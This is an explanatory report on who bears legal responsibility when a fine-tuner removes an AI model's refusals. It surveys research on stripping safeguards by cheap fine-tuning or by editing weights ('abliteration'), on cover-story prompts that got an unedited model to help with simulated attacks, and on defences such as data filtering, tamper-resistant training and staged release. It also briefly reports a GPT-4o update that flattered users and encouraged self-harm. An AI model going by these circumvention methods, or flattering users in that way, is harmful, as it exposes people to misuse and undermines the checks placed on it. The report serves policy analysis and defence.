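# Who answers for safety after a fine-tuner removes an AI model's safeguards

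## The parties, the safeguards and the kinds of responsibility

Most large AI companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. Other people can retrain a model so that it no longer declines, sometimes without meaning to. Responsibility for the changed model could fall on the organisation that built the original, the person who changed it, the platform that distributes it or the business that uses it. The European Union, China and the United States divide that responsibility differently.

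In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a language model and publishes it for anyone to download. A programmer tired of its refusals retrains a copy until they are gone, then uploads the result to a public platform under a pseudonym. A small software firm wants a coding assistant that will help with security testing, finds the programmer's copy and builds it into a product. One of the firm's customers uses the assistant to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and then attacks a medical clinic with it.

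The laboratory is the *original developer*, which trained the model and first released it with safeguards. The programmer is the *fine-tuner*, a term for anyone who changes a released model's weights. The platform is the *host*, which stores and distributes models or runs them for others. The software firm is the *deployer*, which uses a model in a product or service.

Every step before the attack is ordinary business. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines put the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on the public platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) put the number of models on that platform at more than 900,000 and judged that many were modified versions of earlier ones. Real chains are often longer than the invented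 one. Open-weight models tend to pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, often across national borders. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that this makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm. One organisation may also fill several roles. Thinking Machines, for example, also sells a fine-tuning service for the model it released.

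### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine the model's output for any input. The larger of the two models that OpenAI released for download in August 2025 has about 117 billion weights, in a file of a little over 60 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and change it. Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on a much smaller dataset than the original, to fit it to a task such as legal drafting or to a language that the developer neglected. A fine-tuner can also edit the weights directly, without further training. Williams and colleagues use a wider term, "downstream developer", which also includes people who build software around the model without changing its weights.

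Refusals come from training too. The model is shown harmful requests paired with the replies the developer wants, typically short refusals, and its weights are adjusted until such replies become likely. The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so the developer has no separate part to lock before handing over the file.

How much an outsider can do with a model depends on the kind of access they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access. At the first, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second they can use it through an app, at the third they can send it requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and at the fourth they can fine-tune it through an API. People usually call models at these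 four levels "closed" because the developer keeps the weights. At the fifth level the model is "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The top two levels add the training code and data.

Open-weight models are usually not open source, although journalists and companies often call them that. Most developers keep the code and data to themselves, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. The distinction hardly matters for removing refusals, because a fine-tuner needs only the weights. The most advanced open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

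### Safeguards in the weights and around them

A developer that serves a closed model from its own computers can protect it in layers. Software can screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also watch for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break its rules. The model's trained refusals are another layer, and the only one inside the weights.

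When someone downloads a model, the outer layers of safeguards stay behind. Safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are released, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the research group Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. They also recommend keeping dangerous material out of the original training data, so that users can get less of it from a stripped model. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, still considers such filters worth releasing because they prevent accidents, stop unskilled misusers and give deployers something to build into their products.

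So a careful deployer can replace many of the safeguards that don't come with a downloaded model, if it knows that it has to. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections around the company's own products. It adds that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no means "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems that use the models.

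A developer also loses the power to repair or withdraw a model once it releases the weights. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, which was downloaded over 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* likewise describes release as irreversible.

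A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence that accompanies a model's file. But the licence does not technically prevent those uses, and the developer can enforce it only against someone it can find. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

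### How a model loses its refusals

Some fine-tuners remove refusals on purpose. They train the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, or they find the internal activity associated with refusing and edit the weights to suppress it. Both methods cost little compared with the original training. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that fine-tuners have altered specifically to disable safeguards. A security tester or a crime novelist may want such a model as much as a fraudster does. Tse and colleagues point out that one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without needing the skill to make their own.

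Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on transcripts of customer service calls. The transcripts contain nothing harmful, but training changes the weights to fit them, and nothing in the data reinforces refusing dangerous requests, so the model's refusals may weaken. Özcan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed because standard tests often miss them. The bank may then deploy or publish the model in good faith.

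In the third situation, the fine-tuner never holds the weights. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies data and the company trains the new model and keeps it on its own computers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes the sequence as uploading a dataset, starting the job, checking the results and deploying the model through the company's standard API. The customer may erode the model's refusals deliberately or by accident, just as with a downloaded model, but here the company is in a position to notice and intervene. Microsoft, for example, screens the customer's training data, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set level, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

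*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), a technical paper on defending fine-tuning services, puts the burden of safety on the company that runs them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limits on downloads leave the underlying weakness untouched, because fine-tuning can strip safeguards from closed models as well as open ones. The paper is right about the weakness, but it understates the control kept by the seller of a fine-tuning service, who still has the filters, the records and the ability to switch the model off. Those powers don't guarantee safety either. In a 2024 policy brief, Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, warned that no existing defence could reliably prevent harmful customisation of open models, or of closed models with a fine-tuning service.

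### Duties, damages and crimes

"Answering for safety" has three legal senses, and a party can be responsible in one of them and free of the others.

Regulatory duties apply before anyone comes to harm. A law may require a company to test a model, document it, add safeguards or report incidents, and a public authority enforces the requirement with orders and fines. That authority may be the European Commission, the Cyberspace Administration of China or the attorney general of an American state. It could act against the laboratory or the software firm in the invented case even if nobody had attacked the clinic. Williams and colleagues see several advantages in placing such duties directly on fine-tuners. Regulators can step in against a risky modification, and well-meaning fine-tuners learn what the law expects of them. Regulators can also use light duties such as registration to learn more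 about fine-tuners and the risks they pose. The drawback is that regulators would have many people to police. Small fine-tuners may lack the means to comply, or may ignore the rules because they expect no one to check.

Compensation is available only after harm occurs, and the injured party has to pursue it. The clinic would sue in a civil court, where it would usually have to show that the defendant was careless or supplied a defective product, and that this caused its loss. Civil liability can cover dangers that no legislator thought to list, but a judgment against a programmer with no money is worth little to the clinic. To prove causation, the clinic might have to show that the original model would have refused the customer's request. In 2025 Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models, and suggested that the difficulty of proving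 a causal link might be one reason.

Police and prosecutors enforce criminal liability, and the penalty can be prison. It usually depends on what the accused knew or intended. The customer who attacked the clinic is the obvious defendant. The programmer's position is less clear, and a bank that accidentally weakened a model's refusals would rarely have committed a crime. Legislators can, however, create offences that cover the altered model itself, so that prosecutors can act before anyone uses it. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill of 2025 with an offence aimed at AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

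### Knowledge and control

Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and Tse and colleagues also treat this as an open question. Accountability is hard to assign because a single party seldom has knowledge of the model, control over it and the ability to pay.

The original developer knows the model best. It chose the training data, ran the safety tests and generally has the staff and money to do more, so Williams and colleagues consider it a sensible place for regulation to start. But it cannot foresee every modification, and after release it cannot see who is running the model or trace a particular misuse to its source. Making it legally responsible for all modifications would give it a strong reason to stop releasing weights, which would hurt the researchers and small companies that rely on them. But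 if it had no responsibility for modifications, a fine-tuner could cheaply and lawfully remove the safeguards that the law had required.

The fine-tuner seems the natural person to hold responsible because they make the change, but they may be anonymous, have no assets or live in a country whose courts will not help. Even an honest, identifiable fine-tuner often knows only part of how the original developer built the model, and may not realise that its refusals have weakened.

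The host can remove a file from its platform, which puts it out of reach of many casual users but does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. The deployer is easier to find, since it has customers and usually a business address, but it may know the least about the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing fine-tuned models, describes organisations that take models from public platforms with incomplete information about how the supplier made them, and must then decide whether to deploy, block or try to patch them.

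## What removing refusals costs and changes

Researchers usually measure refusal removal by giving a model the same harmful requests before and after they alter it. They report either the share of requests the model declines (the refusal rate) or the share it answers (the compliance rate).

### The first experiments

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful examples. This cost less than 20 cents, and afterwards the model answered almost any harmful request. The team then fine-tuned models on popular datasets with nothing harmful in them, as an honest customer might, and this also weakened refusals, though less.

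The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish released *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). They spent less than $200 to fine-tune Meta's open-weight model, which has 70 billion weights. They used one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two test sets, and it kept its scores on tests of general ability.

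Zhan, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4, a closed model, in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2024). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of safety training.) After training on 340 examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the model complied with harmful requests 95% of the time.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues edited model weights directly and showed that refusal depends heavily on one identifiable pattern of internal activity. According to *Safety Direction Adapter*, some of the Qwen chat models they edited, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful answers to about 80% of a standard set of requests. Hobbyists call the technique "abliteration", and the word appears in the names of shared models.

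Refusals are easy to remove, apparently in part because safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A model that gets past those words without refusing tends to keep answering. Fine-tuning can also do damage beyond the loss of refusals. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can cause bad behaviour on unrelated tasks.

### Model size and the safety gap

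These findings left open whether removing refusals matters more as models grow. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI studied this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (half a billion to 72 billion).

The researchers measured knowledge and compliance separately. They tested knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge a weapons maker would need. They tested compliance with openly dangerous requests they wrote themselves, 283 of them about biological weapons, and had another AI model judge whether each reply complied. They multiplied the two scores to get what they call "effective dangerous capability". The "safety gap" is the difference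 in that number before and after the safeguards are removed. A model that gets 85% of the knowledge questions right but complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores about 0.04. If its compliance rises to 95% and its knowledge stays the same, it scores about 0.81.

On the biology tests, most of the intact Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, though the 70-billion-parameter model complied fairly often even before anyone altered it. The altered models complied with as many as 95%. Accuracy on the test questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals barely changed it. Effective dangerous capability stayed roughly flat across the intact models because the larger ones were also better at refusing, so the gap between intact and altered models widened with size. A developer that tested only the intact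 versions would have seen little sign that the larger models carried more risk.

When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by fine-tuning the models on just 51 harmful examples, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower for quality. The loss was smaller in larger models. Editing the weights directly caused almost no loss, although the team lacked the hardware to try it on the 405-billion-weight model. The claim that removal leaves a model's abilities intact is therefore best supported for direct editing and for large models.

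The combined score measures danger only indirectly. It would be too high for a model that knows the harmless facts but gives poor instructions for a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested only two model families, both with fairly basic safety training. They did not test safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning, though they note that earlier research found such safeguards brittle.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does

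Laboratory experiments show that harmless fine-tuning *can* weaken refusals, but they provide less evidence about the models people share. *Safety Direction Adapter*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, includes an audit of such models.

The researchers began with a census of small text models on Hugging Face with one to two billion weights. They picked four original models with many modified versions, which gave them about 2,700 candidates, and used a keyword filter to cut these to about 1,300. A language model then scored each remaining model's description page on whether it documented the task, the method, the data and any safety concerns. The researchers read the highest-scoring pages and chose a varied selection by hand, deliberately including some models whose makers had removed refusals or trained on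 harmful data. They ended up with nine Llama 3.2 models and five Qwen3 models, including the safety-trained original that served as the reference for each family.

Safety scores run from 0 to 100, and a loss of five points means roughly five more harmful answers per hundred requests, averaged over five test sets. On average, the Llama fine-tunes lost 4.9 points and the Qwen fine-tunes lost none.

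Even the Llama figure needs care, because one of the eight "fine-tunes" behind it is Meta's model from before it was trained to follow instructions, so nobody had removed anything from it. That model lost 17.5 points against the reference. Without it, the average loss falls to about 3.1 points, and the average loss on a separate measure of help with cyberattacks falls from 4.8 points to 0.6.

The averages also hide large differences between models. One Llama fine-tune lost 14 points on safety while another gained 6. In the Qwen family, a coding model called Sushi-Coder lost more than 13 points, and a model tuned to call software functions gained 18. That gain overstates the improvement, because the model also refused far more harmless requests than the original did. Labels were a poor guide to the size of the safety loss. A Llama model advertised as abliterated lost only 1.9 points, much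 less than some models without that label.

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' general ability by about 9 points in both families, more than it lowered safety on average. Dombrowski and colleagues, by contrast, removed refusals by direct editing with almost no loss of general ability.

The audit supports the claim that refusals can erode in practice, and that a buyer cannot predict by how much. It cannot show what share of all shared models have lost their refusals, because the sample favours well-documented models, mixes accidental loss with deliberate removal, and consists mainly of models far smaller than those that worry regulators most.

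### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a much more capable model than any in those studies. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that helped write the open-weight risk guide by Tse and colleagues, announced it on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find security flaws, and that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws. Z.AI gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

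Several organisations then tested the model's abilities. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its results on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes*, by the technology blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026), reports the figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, did so in 56. On 100 tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and Z.AI's previous model in none.

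The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had published its own assessment on September 17. According to Vonk, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. On the same Chrome test, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1% and the best American model 100%. These scores differ greatly from Anthropic's because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen so far from an openly available model.

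These results measure ability, not the effect of removing refusals. Anthropic tested that effect separately, running some tests on the model as Z.AI released it and some on a copy whose weights Anthropic had edited. In the simulated attacks, it ran each variant 50 times.

| Test | State of the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful requests | As released | Refused over 90% |
| Clearly harmful requests | Refusals removed | Refused 2–12% |
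| Simulated attack, with a cover story | As released | Complied in 64% of runs |
| Simulated attack, with the start of the model's reasoning supplied | As released | Complied in 92% of runs |
| Simulated attack | Refusals removed | Complied in 100% of runs |

Removing the refusals took about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The edited model did no worse on science questions. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware to run, so someone with only a laptop would have to rent machines. But other people had posted modified versions within days of the release.

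The results for the unedited model matter just as much for responsibility. A made-up story about a security exercise was enough to get help from it in about two-thirds of runs, so someone who uses a modified copy in an attack might have got much the same help from the original. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already described the previous model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed".

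Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with developers that give their weights away, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open weights. Vonk points out that Anthropic ends its post by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. The finding that refusals can be removed cheaply is still easy to believe, since academic and non-profit researchers had been reporting the same of other models for three years. The comparison with Claude deserves more suspicion. Fasano and colleagues write that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, but Vonk notes that only the cover story could be tried on both. Anthropic's API does not let customers supply the start of the model's reasoning, and outsiders have no Claude weights to edit. Anthropic also says Z.AI released the model "without meaningful safeguards", although Z.AI had spent two weeks strengthening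 them. Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, because whatever Z.AI added could be removed.

### What the law has to deal with

Removing refusals costs so little that a law has to cover anyone with a few thousand dollars, or 20 cents in the case of GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as a few large developers.

Removing refusals also takes very little computing power, which matters because several laws assign duties according to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A modern data-centre GPU running at full speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the 2,200 GPU-hours that Anthropic used on GLM-5.3 come to about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a faster chip would not come close to closing the gap. Someone can therefore make a major change to a model's safety with far less compute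 than a company might use to teach it Finnish, even though the language training may leave its refusals largely intact.

A model keeps most of its abilities when a fine-tuner removes its refusals. The fine-tuner usually adds no dangerous knowledge, but makes the knowledge from the original developer's training easier to get at. A rule that applies only when a modification adds new capabilities would miss this, because the altered model may score the same as the original on every test of knowledge. It would also be odd to treat the fine-tuner as a minor contributor, since the original model would have kept much of that knowledge from a casual user.

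Some fine-tuners remove refusals without meaning to, like the bank in the earlier example. Criminal law would rarely apply to the bank, but a duty to test the model after fine-tuning might lead it to discover the problem, if it knew about the duty and included dangerous requests in its tests.

### Evidence of real harm

These experiments counted answers to test questions, or attacks on software that researchers had set up as a target. None measured harm to anyone. A model with a compliance rate of 95% attempts an answer 95 times in a hundred, but the rate does not show whether the answers work, whether a criminal could carry them out, or whether the criminal could have found the same information elsewhere.

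GLM-5.3 offers a partial check on predictions of harm, because its weights were public and modified copies appeared quickly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (summarised in Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against the most alarming predictions, which implied quick and visible damage. But a month is a short time, and investigators may find the malicious code without learning which model wrote it or whether someone had altered that model first.

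Williams and colleagues had already found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models in 2025, before GLM-5.3. To measure the effect of refusal removal, researchers would need to know how often people used a modified model to cause harm, and how often they would have failed with the original. They would also have to count the benefits, such as security flaws that defenders found with a model that no longer refused to look for them. Nobody has published these figures. The case for regulating refusal removal therefore rests mainly on what modified models can do in tests, and on the judgement that waiting for proof of serious harm would be a mistake.

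## What an original developer can do about later removal

A law can reasonably require an original developer to do only what it is able to do. No developer has yet released model weights that reliably refuse harmful requests whatever a fine-tuner does to them. A developer can still influence how hard the safeguards are to remove, how much knowledge remains in the model after they are removed, and when and on what terms people can download it.

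### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If the original developer keeps papers on making viruses more infectious out of the training data, a model stripped of its refusals will still try to answer questions on that subject, but it will know less. In the terms Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure the safety gap, filtering the training data lowers a model's knowledge score but doesn't change its compliance score.

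In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filter had two stages. First, a simple program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen", which came to about 8% of the main training set. A small language model then classified the flagged documents to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

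The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions similar to those Dombrowski and colleagues used. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they discarded the questions that a model could guess. They also wrote a version in which the model never sees the answers side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

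O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. They trained the filtered models twice through about 24,000 scientific documents of the kind the filter had removed, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back, so a bank that retrains such a model on customer service calls would not restore it by accident.

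The researchers acknowledge that ten thousand training steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect attackers to be limited instead by a lack of good training material. The documents and test questions they borrowed had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. They did not test how much of it an attacker would need.

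Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one, and a model connected to a search engine has much the same access to information. Filtering also seems to do little about harmful behaviour that doesn't require rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A developer can filter out knowledge of virology, but can hardly remove a model's ability to write fraudulent business letters while keeping its ability to write good ones.

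A partial filter may achieve very little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model family. They compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. Half a dataset still gives a model plenty to learn from, so the finding is compatible with O'Brien's.

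Moonshot, a Chinese developer, filtered the training of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit its hacking skills. It announced the model on the Kimi blog in October 2026 as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, with the weights to follow by November 4. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise during training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

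In Moonshot's own test, a model gets a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the source code and a short hint, and must take control of the program. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%.

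The cuts therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and by its own figures it succeeded, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model. But 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download, and it was measured before any retraining on the missing material.

Biology may suit filtering better than hacking does. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of particular protocols and results, which a model learns from particular documents. Writing an exploit draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot also started from a finished model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Another recent example also suggests that hacking ability is harder to filter out. According to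 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer left out exploit collections, malware source code and practical guidance for attackers, and still rated the model's hacking ability as "competent but clearly bounded".

### Training safeguards to resist tampering

In tamper-resistant training, a developer tries to make safeguards so hard to remove that the effort is closer to retraining the model than to a brief fine-tune. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful material scrambles its internal activity while harmless material leaves it unchanged. Other methods simulate the attack by disturbing the model's internal activity during training and teaching it to behave safely anyway.

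O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering against people who could only send the model requests. It also made up for one of filtering's weaknesses, because models with circuit breaking did badly on the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. The two methods together gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attack in which the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passage.

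Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text also quickly removed the protection that circuit breaking provides. This is a serious defect in a safeguard meant for open weights, because an honest fine-tuner could remove it without noticing. Researchers have defeated the published defences of this kind, often with no more than a few hundred steps of further training. Tse and colleagues add that the usual tests can make such defences look more durable than they are.

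Tse and colleagues mention two newer ideas that may work better. One is to put a model's dangerous knowledge in separate modules, which the developer can hold back at release. The other is encryption that would let a model run or be changed only with the developer's authorisation. Researchers have shown the modular approach only in small models, and nobody has demonstrated the encryption in a model near the frontier. For now, a developer can use tamper-resistant training to make removal slower and raise its cost above the few thousand dollars it took for GLM-5.3. The developer cannot promise that refusals will last, and a law requiring them to last would in effect prohibit open weights.

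### Testing the model as if the safeguards were gone

If a developer has to assume that someone will remove its model's refusals, it can remove them itself before release and test what the model can do.

Wallace and colleagues ran such a test for OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training tools, they first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its general abilities remained intact. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

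For biology, the researchers let the model practise with a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. They then tested it on four sets of questions about planning a biological attack, practical laboratory knowledge and correcting faulty experiments. The altered model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one set and did worse on the others, and it was still worse than human experts at correcting protocols. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

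The result was different for hacking. The researchers trained the model on 264 security puzzles, but its improvement on harder, unseen ones was no more than chance could explain. Without hints, both it and o3 failed every attempt to break into five simulated networks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of the model's failures came from general problems, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early.

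OpenAI used the results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the level defined as "High" in OpenAI's internal safety policy, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach that level in either field. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release.

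The comparison with other open models was cautious, because the researchers gave only their own model the extra training and so probably underestimated the other models. The worst-case estimate is less secure, because their training sets were small, their software for running the model was basic, and they did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Future attackers will also have better tools.

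Judging each release by what is already available can also let the total danger grow, because each developer can add a little to the best existing open model and call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

Thinking Machines ran a similar study on its Inkling models in 2026, reasoning that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard in open weights. It fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, found that they gave no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models, and released the originals. Tse and colleagues want to require this kind of test before any open release of a frontier model. Under their scheme, a developer should publish weights without restrictions only if the risk would be broadly acceptable even after someone removed the model's safeguards or maliciously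 retrained it.

### Releasing the weights in stages

A developer can offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. Until then, the developer can still filter requests and outputs, keep records and close accounts. Defenders can also use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers can run it privately.

Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. During the two-week delay, it gave access first to its security partners and then to more users through its API. Axios reported that Z.AI's models had by then found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

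Z.AI's two-week delay left little time to repair software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that lag at four to seven months for the leading open models of mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Two more weeks would lengthen a four-month lag by little more than a tenth. The delay was also too short for some outside scrutiny, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 almost five weeks after the announcement, when the weights were already out.

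Z.AI also announced at the start roughly how long the delay would last. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, write that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines argues for a stricter version, in which a developer widens access only when the evidence supports it and may never reach the last stage. It suggests a hosted fine-tuning service as an intermediate stage. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking.

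A staged release lets the developer change its mind, and its value depends on whether bad results would stop the next stage. Once the weights are released, the earlier stages do not prevent a fine-tuner from removing the model's refusals.

### Licence terms

Some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta does with military use. Others choose the MIT licence, which is short, very permissive and comes from open-source software. It lets anyone use, change, share and sell the material if they include the copyright notice and licence text, and it disclaims the developer's liability. Z.AI used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2 and for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

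In the invented case, the MIT licence would allow the programmer to remove the model's refusals and publish the result, as long as the notice stays in place. A more restrictive licence could forbid the removal itself, or uses such as writing ransomware. However, not every restriction concerns safety. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 as restrictive, but a limit on commercial use, for example, would not protect refusals.

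Normally only the party that granted the licence can enforce it, and that is usually the original developer. It would sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement, although in many countries it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Under the MIT licence, it could complain of little more than a missing notice. The medical clinic that suffered the attack ordinarily could not sue under the licence because it is not a party to it, and regulators enforce statutes rather than private licence terms. Even if the developer can find the fine-tuner, it may not think a lawsuit is worth the expense.

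Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions on an original model do not reliably reappear when someone uploads a modified version. The software firm that finds the programmer's copy may therefore never learn that the original developer restricted its use. A licence is most useful with honest businesses that read it, and it gives the developer grounds for asking a host to take a copy down.

### Which measures could become duties

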